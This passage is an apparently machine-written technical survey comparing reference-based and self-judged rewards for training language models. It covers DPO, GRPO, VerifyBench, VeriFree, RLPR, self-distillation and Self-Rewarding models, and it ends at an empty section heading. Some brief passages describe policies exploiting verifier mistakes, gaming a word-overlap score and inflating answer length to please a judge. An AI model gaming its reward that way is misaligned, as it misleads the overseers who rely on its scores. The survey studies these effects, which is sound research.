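# Self-Evaluation of Language Model Outputs With and Without Reference Answers

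## Scoring a model's own answers, with and without a reference

A language model is a program trained to continue text, and it can write many different answers to one question. Developers improve such models by scoring the answers and training on the scores. In self-evaluation, the model that wrote the answers, or a frozen copy of it, scores them. In reference-based evaluation, the scorer is given a reference, which is a known good answer to the question. The reference can be anything from the final number of a maths problem to a full response by an expert or a stronger model. In reference-free evaluation, the scorer has only the question, the answer and whatever it can work out.

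Reference answers give the score a basis outside the model, but someone has to supply them, and for many questions nobody has. Having the model score its own answers without a reference needs only computing time, but the scores may be wrong on the same questions as the answers.

The policy is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. A judge is a language model that scores, compares or criticises answers. A verifier is any procedure that returns "correct" or "incorrect", whether a matching rule, a program or a judge. The reward is the number the policy is trained to increase.

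### Sample, score, update

Almost every method here uses the same loop. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, presents it as an algorithm. The program draws a batch of questions and takes a snapshot of the policy, which is the model being trained. The snapshot generates a group of answers to each question (64 in that paper), and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The program then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with a new snapshot. Because each round produces new answers, the scorer has to grade them during training rather than in advance.

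One way to score answers is pointwise, rating each answer by itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model rate its own answers from 0 to 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the same answer can get a different rating each time, they averaged three sampled ratings.

A pairwise comparison records which of two answers is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, note that pointwise scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. Comparisons are steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, from 10 pairs for 5 answers to 2,016 for 64. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same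 in only 65% of cases. To correct for this, they ran both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

A judge can also write a critique explaining what is wrong with an answer. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its own answer and then rewrites it, without any training. A training update needs a number or a ranking, so a critique in the loop is usually paired with one. Yuan and colleagues prompted the model to write a justification of up to 100 words and then give the score.

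Two updates dominate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train directly on pairs. Each pair holds a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l* to the same question, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here π(w) is the probability that the policy gives the winning answer, and π₀(w) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model. Lowering this loss raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with the largest corrections on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues used labels from people. In self-evaluation, the model supplies the labels. Yuan and colleagues sampled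 four answers to each prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and discarded ties. Training then ignores the size of the gap between scores, so a 5 against a 4 counts as much as a 5 against a 0.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, uses every score in the group. It turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

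A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from an earlier version. Only differences in reward within the group count. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, a group whose answers all get the same reward contributes nothing, however many of them are wrong. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, most simply a match with a known answer.

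Neither formula has a term for truth. Both push the policy towards whatever the scorer prefers.

### Who judges, and what the judge sees

The judge of a model's answers can be the current model, a frozen copy of it, or another model. Yuan and colleagues used the current model because they wanted the judge to improve along with the policy instead of staying at its initial level. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy to keep the feedback stable, and preferred it to a stronger outside judge so that any gain would come from the model's own abilities. They relied on the observation that models are often better at telling good answers from bad than at writing good ones. When the judge is another model, the policy may be learning from that model's knowledge.

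Judges also differ in what they see besides the question and the answer, and some see nothing else. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had one model answer maths problems, judge its own answers and train on those judgements. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a frozen copy of the base model reads the question, the accompanying evidence and one proposed answer, and says whether the answer is correct. For general requests, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reward model on the judgements of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair of responses four times in random order.

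A judge may also get a rubric, a list of criteria. Yuan and colleagues put the same general rubric in their prompt for every question. The frozen judge in *Grad2Reward* and the judge in Rubrics as Rewards get criteria written for each question. In Rubrics as Rewards, as summarised in *Dr.Credit* (2026), a language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores.

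A judge that has a reference can compare answers against it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the initial version of a model choose between the model's answers, using a stronger model's response as the reference. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked solution when it graded other models' maths answers.

Finally, the judge may see the result of an external check, which runs outside the model and needs no reference answer. *PrismaCoder* (2026) trains a model that writes code for visual output. The system first runs the code, gives zero to anything that fails to run or render, and passes the rest to a judge model along with the rendered result. *S3Gym* (2026) is a looser case, in which an agent scores its own steps in an interactive environment where some consequences of a step are visible immediately.

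| Besides question and answer, the judge sees | Current model judges | Frozen copy judges | Another model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Zhou | *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (baseline) | *DeepSeek-R1* (general requests) |
| A rubric | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Rubrics as Rewards, in *Dr.Credit* |
| A reference | – | Shi and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues (maths grading) |
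| Result of an external check | *S3Gym* | – | *PrismaCoder* |

Nothing rules out systems in the two empty cells, and some existing systems don't fit neatly into one cell. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the judge gets a rubric and a source text or reference solution that the policy never sees. References can also be used earlier, to train the judge. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a policy to judge its own maths answers and rewards verdicts that agree with a rule-based verifier. The trained model can then judge new answers without a reference in the prompt.

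Some scorers use no judge. A matching rule compares the final answer with the reference. An intrinsic reward is based on the policy's own probabilities or on agreement among its samples, for example by treating the most frequent answer as correct.

The word "reference" has a second meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. The frozen starting copy π₀ in the DPO formula is called the "reference model". Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) call the reward in *SimPO* "reference-free" because it doesn't use that copy. The reward is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of an answer, and the term is unrelated to reference answers. Conversely, Shi and colleagues trained one version of their model with a judge that saw no reference answer, but the DPO update still used a reference model. From here on, "reference" always means a known good answer.

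### Eight answers to one question

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents, but 10 cents comes to mind first. Suppose a weak model writes eight answers to this puzzle, three ending in 5 cents and five in 10 cents.

Each answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The group mean is 3/8, or 0.375. Dividing by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does in its statement of GRPO, gives a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77, so the update makes "5 cents" more likely.

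Without the reference, the answers can be scored by majority vote. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) gives a formula for this reward in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer in the group and 0 otherwise. Here the most frequent answer is 10 cents, so the mean becomes 0.625, the standard deviation stays the same, and the signs swap, giving +0.77 for each wrong answer and −1.29 for each right one. The rarer answer always gets the normalized reward of larger magnitude, so the vote penalizes each right answer more than the reference penalized each wrong one. In training on pairs, the vote likewise reverses the label on all fifteen pairings of a right answer with a wrong one.

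A self-judge could produce the same update as the reference, if it passes only the three right answers, or as the vote, if it passes only the five wrong ones. If it passes all eight, which is quite possible when every solution reads smoothly, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

To side with the reference, the judge would need more than the usual reference-free signals. Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, review these signals (the probability of the text, the model's stated confidence, and agreement among its samples) and note that a wrong answer can score well on each. Here agreement certainly favours 10 cents, and probability and confidence may well too.

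The judge could solve the puzzle from scratch and compare its answer with the candidate. Zhou shows that a judge that commits to its own answer before using the candidate, and accepts only an exact match, passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its rate of false positives (wrong answers accepted) therefore cannot exceed its own error rate. This guarantee is useful when the judge is a good solver, but it does little for this model. If the judge solves the puzzle just as the policy did, it will answer 10 cents five times in eight. On average, it will then pass wrong answers 62.5% of the time and right ones 37.5% of the time, which amounts to the majority vote with added noise.

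A fresh attempt helps when the judge is better at solving the problem than the policy was while sampling, for instance because the judge has room to reason. In Zhou's main experiment, the policy answered grade-school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and got about 20% right. The same model, acting as judge, could solve roughly 93% of the problems the policy had missed. Having the judge commit to its own answer first cut its false-positive rate on the policy's wrong answers to 1.2%. The rate was still 71.9% with a prompt that only told the judge to recompute.

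A judge can also check an answer to this puzzle with less work by substituting it into the question. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the pair costs $1.20, which contradicts the question. This check requires neither the reference nor the judge's own solution. Many problems can't be checked this way, though, and a judge may fail to use what it knows. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answers it was judging misled it. In a small trial, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, in 6 when told to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference solution.

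### From word overlap to model judges

Early automatic metrics scored generated text by comparing it with references. BLEU, from 2002, counts the short runs of words that a machine translation shares with human translations of the same sentence. ROUGE, from 2004, applies a similar count to summaries. Both take little compute, give repeatable scores, and suit tasks where good outputs use much the same words. They suit chat assistants less well, because two good replies to an open question may share few phrases. Zheng and colleagues judged such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions and used language models as judges instead. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

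Most of those judgements used no reference, and researchers soon moved from measuring finished models with them to training new ones. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained a model that supplied its own rewards. Other work still used references. *DeepSeek-R1* used rules to match final answers in mathematics, and Shi and colleagues tried ROUGE as a training reward, although a model judge given the same references produced better results.

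The choice of scorer became pressing because there were so many answers to score. Zheng and colleagues collected about 30,000 human votes in a month on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two anonymous models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total. At the Arena's early pace, collecting that many votes would have taken almost fifteen years. One pass over the roughly 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath*, at 64 answers each, requires 9.2 million scores. Even the pairwise method of Shi and colleagues required 600,000 comparisons for 60,000 prompts.

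One reference answer can score all 64 attempts at a question, but each new question needs its own. He and colleagues argue that supplying these answers requires prohibitive human effort as training grows, and that reliable answers get harder to obtain once models match or pass the experts who would write them.

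## The case for checking answers against references

A reference can contain information the model lacks, so a reward based on it can correct the model instead of reflecting the model's existing judgment. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work for a strong version of this claim, that a model that rewards itself can only "sharpen" what it already covers. A model covers a question if the right answer appears among many samples. In the bat-and-ball example, the right answer did appear, but the majority vote sharpened the wrong one.

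Matching answers against a reference also depends on coverage. If all eight answers to that puzzle had been 10 cents, a matching rule would have taught the model nothing, even with the right answer in the dataset. Methods also differ in how much information from the reference they pass to the model. A matching rule gives one bit per answer, while other methods give a graded score or feedback on every token.

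### Matching rules

The simplest form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a matching rule. The model puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, so a program can extract it and compare it with the reference.

An exact match compares the model's answer and the reference as strings of characters. It needs a reference that people write in only one way, such as a whole number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Many answers can be written in more than one way. If the reference is 8/5, as in an example from *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), then 1.6 is also right. A symbolic checker parses both answers as mathematics and tests whether they are equal, so it needs a reference that a program can parse, such as a number, a formula or a set.

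Rules like these take almost no compute, and a wrong solution can't pass just by being fluent. But the rules do much worse outside mathematics. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, had people label sampled answers to 50 maths prompts and 50 general ones, then measured how well each scorer ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A matching rule scored 0.95 on the maths prompts but 0.61 on the general ones, mainly because it rejected correct answers whose wording it couldn't handle.

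### Judges that see the reference

A judge model can recognize a correct answer even when its wording differs from the reference, so the reference can be any short answer in ordinary language. Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to do this, while others train a small one. Zhou and colleagues compare their own method with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on data from Gemini 2.0 Flash. They list the drawbacks of such verifiers: the judge has to be good, it takes up memory throughout training, and the policy may learn to exploit its mistakes.

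In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately judges check answers against references. They collected reasoning questions with reference answers from 41 sources and kept those whose answer was a number, an expression, a multiple-choice selection or a short string, leaving out proofs and open-ended questions. Twenty-two models wrote 176,000 answers to 8,000 of the questions. At least two people checked each shortlisted answer, and another annotator settled disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, so guessing scores 50%.

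The team then removed the references from the judges' prompts and ran the test again.

| Judge | Accuracy with reference | Accuracy without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

Qwen3-32B made five times as many errors without the reference as with it (21.1% against 4.2%). This is probably the best evidence for checking answers against references, because only the reference changed between the two runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference did slightly better than the 235-billion-parameter model without it. The smallest model in the table gained nothing, so a judge needs some competence to use a reference. A symbolic checker, math-verify, scored 67% overall, with 86% on numbers but only 52% on strings.

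These figures have two limitations. The benchmark treats the reference as correct, so it would also credit a judge for agreeing with a mistaken reference. A judge without a reference has to solve the problem or find the flaw itself, so the scores in the second column should rise as models improve. In 2025 they were already well above chance for most judges.

Comparing an answer with a reference isn't always easy either. Judges tended to reject answers that gave the right values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified. To build a harder test, VerifyBench-Hard, Yan and colleagues generated about 1.45 million more answers and drew on cases where five strong judges split three to two. After human labelling, they had 1,000 answers, 709 of them wrong. The best judges scored 87.9%. Qwen3-32B, one of the five used to pick the cases, scored 71.8%, barely more than the 70.9% it would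 have got by rejecting every answer.

Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with various scorers. Scorers that did well on VerifyBench produced larger gains on maths tests, and weak ones could leave the model worse than it was before training.

### Judging a question after getting it wrong

The judges in VerifyBench mostly graded other models' answers. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B answer free-form questions and then each judge all three sets of answers, including its own. Each judge saw the question, the answer and a reference, and returned "true" or "false" with a short explanation. The study used 100 questions from each of three datasets and compared the verdicts with the majority view of three human annotators.

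They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of answers on which the judge and the annotators agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Single judges had kappas between 0.63 and 0.78 on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common falsehoods, and between 0.69 and 0.93 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. A majority vote of the three judges usually agreed more closely with the annotators than a single judge did.

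Badshah and Sajjad also report that models given the reference could correctly judge answers to questions they had gotten wrong. They don't say how often this happened, but their tables imply a minimum. According to the annotators, GPT-3.5 got 54 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions wrong. When it judged its own 100 answers, its kappa with the annotators was 0.63, so it disagreed with them on about 20 at most. It must therefore have rejected at least about 34 of its 54 wrong answers.

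The study did not test GPT-3.5 without a reference, so it can't show how many of these answers the model would have rejected anyway. Zheng and colleagues made that comparison in a small trial with GPT-4, and the reference prevented most of the mistakes.

A judge can also follow a reference too closely. When asked for Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, one model wrote "one small step for man". The annotators accepted this, while the judges marked it false because it left out the "a" before "man". Badshah and Sajjad count this in the judges' favour, but the annotators' verdict seems more sensible for most purposes.

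### Rewarding the probability of the reference

Other methods use the model's own probabilities instead of a separate judge. The model writes its reasoning, the training program replaces the model's final answer with the reference, and the reward depends on the probability the model assigns to the reference. This is a form of self-evaluation, but the reference determines which answer's probability the reward uses.

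In VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, the reward is

R = π(y* | x, z)

where x is the question, z the model's reasoning and y* the reference. Suppose only one string counts as correct. After reasoning z, a matching rule would pay 1 if the model went on to write y* and 0 otherwise, so its average payment is exactly π(y* | x, z). If the model would write "5 cents" three times in ten, the rule pays 1 or 0 depending on the draw, while VeriFree pays 0.3 every time. The two rewards are equal on average, but VeriFree's is less noisy. It also gives some signal when every sampled answer is wrong, because reasoning that leaves "5 cents" a 2% chance earns more than reasoning that leaves it 0.1%.

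The reference can be any text, with no need for a parser or a judge, but in practice it has to be short. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose references had fewer than seven tokens. The score is the product of the token probabilities, so a long reference scores near zero even when the model predicts it well. For example, 100 tokens at 90% each give about 0.00003. A single unlikely token can also have too large an effect on the score. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and raising the first by just 0.04, to 0.05, multiplies the score by five.

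Their own method, RLPR, averages the token probabilities instead:

r = (1/|y*|) Σₜ π(y*ₜ | x, z, y*₍<ₜ₎)

In the example, the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the same average computed without the reasoning and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction keeps the reward small when the model could have guessed the reference without reasoning. In the human-labelled comparison above, the probability reward ranked answers better than the trained verifier did, especially on general questions.

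Results from training are closer. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, VeriFree reached 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, against 65.9% with a model verifier. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two nearly tied. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and reported averages across seven tests of 53.6% for RLPR, 52.6% for a matching rule, 52.0% for a trained verifier and 49.4% for VeriFree. Each team's own method came out ahead in its main comparison, so the ranking is uncertain. The results do support the claim that a likelihood reward can do about as well as a verifier, without the need to run one.

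Using the logarithm of the probability avoids the problem of tiny numbers. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the reference's tokens, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-probability was the only reward of this kind to work in all their settings. With long references, though, the method turned into imitation. When they trained a Llama model on proofs, its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and the final model predicted the reference proofs no better than one trained simply to reproduce them.

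### The model as its own teacher

The methods so far give one score to a whole answer. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD), from Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, gives feedback on every token. It uses two copies of one model. The student sees only the question and writes an attempt. The teacher, frozen at the starting weights, has a reference solution in its prompt as well. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's attempt, the program computes which next tokens the teacher would favour, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

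L = (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ D( π₀(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) ‖ π(· | x, ŷ₍<ₙ₎) )

where ŷ is the attempt, π₀ the teacher, π the student, and D a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose an attempt at the puzzle has got as far as "so the ball costs". The student may strongly favour "10" as the next token, and a copy that has read the solution should favour it less. The student can learn from that even if none of its attempts ever reaches 5 cents.

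OPSD typically uses a worked solution as its reference, and Zhao and colleagues had up to 30,000 problems with reasoning attached. On three competition-maths tests, Qwen3-1.7B rose from an average of 37.1% to 42.5% after 100 training steps, while GRPO with a matching reward reached 37.7% at its best checkpoints. The advantage didn't hold for larger models. At 8 billion parameters, OPSD scored 63.4% after 100 steps and GRPO 64.0% at its best. OPSD scored higher, at 64.8%, only when the team picked its best checkpoints too. It also generated far fewer tokens in training, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem compared with GRPO's eight of up to 16,000 each.

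By the information argument, references should help most in OPSD, because the teacher has the whole solution. Later experiments cast doubt on this. In the original set-up, the teacher had the solution and also ran in the model's "thinking" mode, which is meant for long reasoning, while the student answered directly. The student could therefore improve by picking up reasoning habits the model already had.

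In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) tested what the reference contributes by leaving it out. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 percentage points with no reference, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, 2.4 with the correct answer alone, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The advantage of the polished solution over no reference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In SmolLM3-3B, a full reasoning trace added 2 points at step 50, but by step 100 every version had fallen below the starting model.

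Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, got a stranger result when they trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems. They tested it in direct-answer mode, where it averaged 35.6% before training. With a thinking teacher, it reached 59.4% when the teacher was given the correct solution and 60.3% when the teacher was given none. With a teacher in direct-answer mode, it reached 59.5% when the teacher was given the correct solution and 67.6% when the teacher was given the solution to a different problem.

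The two studies found different effects from unrelated solutions, which did about two points worse than the right ones in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Both sets of results imply that improvement under OPSD isn't good evidence that the model learned from the reference. Both studies used small models and short training runs, so a better design might still get more out of the reference. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points to the standard method's reliance on a single complete solution for every target. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) treats the teacher's context as something to vary and lists alternatives, including solutions chosen by majority vote, which need no outside supervision.

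### Known answers and unchecked reasoning

Supporters of references are fairly open about the limits of these methods. Matching rules cover little besides mathematics, though test cases provide a similar check for code. Judges and likelihood rewards work in other subjects, but only for questions with a known and usually short answer. Some researchers use whole model responses as references for open-ended requests, which makes the comparison looser. Even a short question may have several correct answers. When Zhou and colleagues gave VeriFree a set of equivalent answers to each question instead of one, results improved slightly, and they list the reliance on a single answer as a minor limitation. Badshah and Sajjad add that references may be inaccurate and that a true-or-false verdict doesn't capture finer differences in quality.

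A larger gap is that matching the reference doesn't show that the reasoning is valid. Suppose a model attempts the puzzle by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 and splitting the remaining 10 cents equally between the two objects "to be fair". It gets 5 cents, which matches the reference, so the attempt earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The update then makes every token of the attempt more likely. Likelihood rewards have the same weakness, since they reward reasoning only for making the reference more probable. Labels for each step would catch the error, but Zhao and colleagues call them prohibitively expensive to collect. Their own method gives feedback on each step, but it measures how closely the step fits the predictions of a copy of the model that was given the solution, not whether the step is valid.

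## The case for letting the model judge its own answers

A judge that reads the whole answer can reject a solution that reaches the correct answer of 5 cents by splitting 10 cents "to be fair", which a matching rule would accept. It can also score work that has no final answer to match, such as a proof or a summary. The case for using the model as its own judge rests on three claims: checking an answer is often easier than producing one; a model that produces some right answers can therefore pick them out from its wrong ones; and references will run out as models become more capable than the people who would write them.

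Countdown, a number puzzle, shows how checking an answer can take less effort than finding one. The player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. In an example from *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, by Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 19. Finding an answer takes some trial and error, while checking (7 × 3) − 2 takes two operations. A model's generation-verification gap is how much better it is at checking answers than at producing them. Tools can widen the gap, since a judge that can run code can test an answer that the policy had to reach by reasoning alone. But some tasks have little or no gap. The obvious way to check the product of two long numbers is to multiply them again, and a model that hasn't learned someone's birthplace can't find it by rereading its own guess.

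If a model can pick out its right answers, as in the best case for the bat-and-ball puzzle, its verdicts can train it as well as a reference could. But a model that can solve a question may still misjudge answers to it. *S2J* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did this on an average of 37.3% of the questions it could solve. Training that also rewarded the judge for solving the question cut the figure to 21.1%, so at least some of the misjudgments happened because the model wasn't using what it knew.

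Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback, which people can't supply. A reward model trained on human preferences may be no better than the people who gave them, and once frozen it can't improve. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that open problems in mathematics have no known solution to use as a reference. They add that people can find mistakes in a proof without one, as any referee of a new theorem has to. These are good reasons to want an alternative to references, but only evidence from training can show whether a model's own judgement is good enough to be that alternative.

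### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues tried the idea in January 2024 on Llama 2 70B. They took 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset, and trained the model to imitate the answers. They also made 1,630 examples of judging by having a fine-tuned model write a justification and a score for answers that people had already ranked. They kept the examples where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Training on both sets produced the first model, M₁.

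A fixed chat model then wrote new prompts in the style of the human ones, and M₁ answered them and scored its own answers with the additive prompt, which gives one point for each of five qualities. Before any training on judging, the model's scores ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with one that offered five grades of quality as a multiple-choice question.

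Training M₁ with DPO on 3,964 pairs, each made of the best and worst answers to a prompt, produced M₂. M₂ then wrote and judged its own answers, which gave 6,942 pairs for training M₃. Training only on the best answers didn't help.

They measured the quality of the answers with AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. They measured the quality of the judging by comparing the model's judgments with human rankings kept out of training.

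| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ (human-scored examples only) | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M₂ (one round of self-judged pairs) | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M₃ (two rounds) | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The judge improved along with the policy, even though it saw no new examples of judging after M₁. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But most of the improvement came earlier, when training on the 1,630 human-ranked examples raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training added only three points.

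The doubled win rate should also be discounted somewhat, because M₃'s answers were more than twice as long as M₁'s, and longer answers tend to get higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models' answers in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, which is somewhat reassuring. Accuracy didn't improve in the same way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the score fell from 60.3% for M₁ to 57.7% for M₃, and the AlpacaEval results showed no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. The researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. They expected the gains to level off, but ran too few rounds to see this.

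### When winning and losing answers grow alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the procedure for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the winning and losing answers became closer in quality, which can make the procedure stall. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so as the model improves, its worst answers improve too. Reinforcement learning also tends to make its answers less varied. GPT-4o-mini scored the winners and losers in each round, and the difference between their scores shrank ninefold.

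This matters because of how DPO works. The direction of its update depends on

∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)

where the first term is the change to the model that would make the winning answer *w* more likely, and the second is the change that would do the same for the losing answer *l*. If the network represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the terms nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations. A perfect judge wouldn't help at that point, because the pair contains almost nothing to learn from.

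Their remedy takes the winning and losing answers from different stages of training. The losing answer comes from the original model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes another set of answers. If the current model scores the best of these above its own best answer, that one becomes the winning answer. The team then trains the current model on the improved pairs.

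Each round of the new method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four of the original. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the new method and 19.69% with the original. Qwen2.5-7B reached 34.4 with the new method and 21.5 with the original on Arena-Hard, another set of prompts where a model judges the answers.

Better pairs made a large difference with the same kind of judge and about the same computing budget, so the judge was probably not the only cause of the earlier stalling. The method still depended on outside judgement at the start, when GPT-4o scored the answers in the judging examples. The team kept the 1,871 examples in which GPT-4o's ranking matched the dataset's existing ratings.

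### Ranking answers in pairs

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) drops the human-scored examples and gives its model, Qwen3-8B, only prompts. The model writes four answers to each prompt and then compares every pair, on the reasoning that picking the better of two answers is easier than scoring each one. It judges each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order, for 24 judgements in all. An answer's reward is based on the share of its 12 comparisons that it wins.

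The judgements earn rewards too:

reward for a judgement = sign(win rate of the answer it chose − win rate of the answer it rejected)

The reward for a judgement is +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 if the two answers tie. Suppose answer A has won two-thirds of its comparisons and answer B one-third. Judgements in favour of A over B get +1, and those in favour of B get −1. A version of GRPO then uses both kinds of reward, so one update trains the model to write and to judge.

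Ou and colleagues also guard against the judge's bias toward longer answers. They count a comparison only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and they give a shorter winner more credit than a longer one. Without this control, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few rounds of training instead of staying at around 600.

A few dozen training steps raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, from 52.37% to 59.90%. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the size, scored 62.16%. The team also removed parts of the method one at a time:

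| Version | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37% |
| Full method | 59.90% |
| No reward for judgements | 54.50% |
| No reward for answers | 51.47% |
| No swapping of order | 54.01% |

Rewarding consistent judgements evidently helps, although the reward contains no information about which answer is better. It trains the judge to agree with its own majority verdict. This should remove random errors, but it will also reinforce any consistent bias, such as a preference for a confident tone. In line with this concern, the judge trained without swapping the order of the answers came to favour whichever answer it saw second.

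The team also ran Yuan and colleagues' method on the same model, leaving out its human examples so that neither method had outside information. The resulting model scored 51.29%, slightly below the untrained model. The earlier success may therefore have required the human-scored examples, though pointwise scoring may also work poorly for this model.

Ou and colleagues directly compare self-judgement with references once, on summaries of news articles. Alongside the self-judged model, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B with a reward for word overlap (ROUGE) with human-written summaries. GPT-4o preferred the self-judged model's summaries, with a win rate of 99.17%. The reference-trained model's summaries were only about a fifth as long. Ou and colleagues blame either poor human summaries or a model that had learned to exploit the overlap score. This result supports self-judgement where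 references are weak, but word overlap is a crude way to use a reference, and Shi and colleagues did better with a model judge.

GPT-4 models did most of the grading in these studies, and their grades mostly measured preference. Puzzles and integrals give a stricter test because a program can check which answers are right.

### Judging puzzles and integrals

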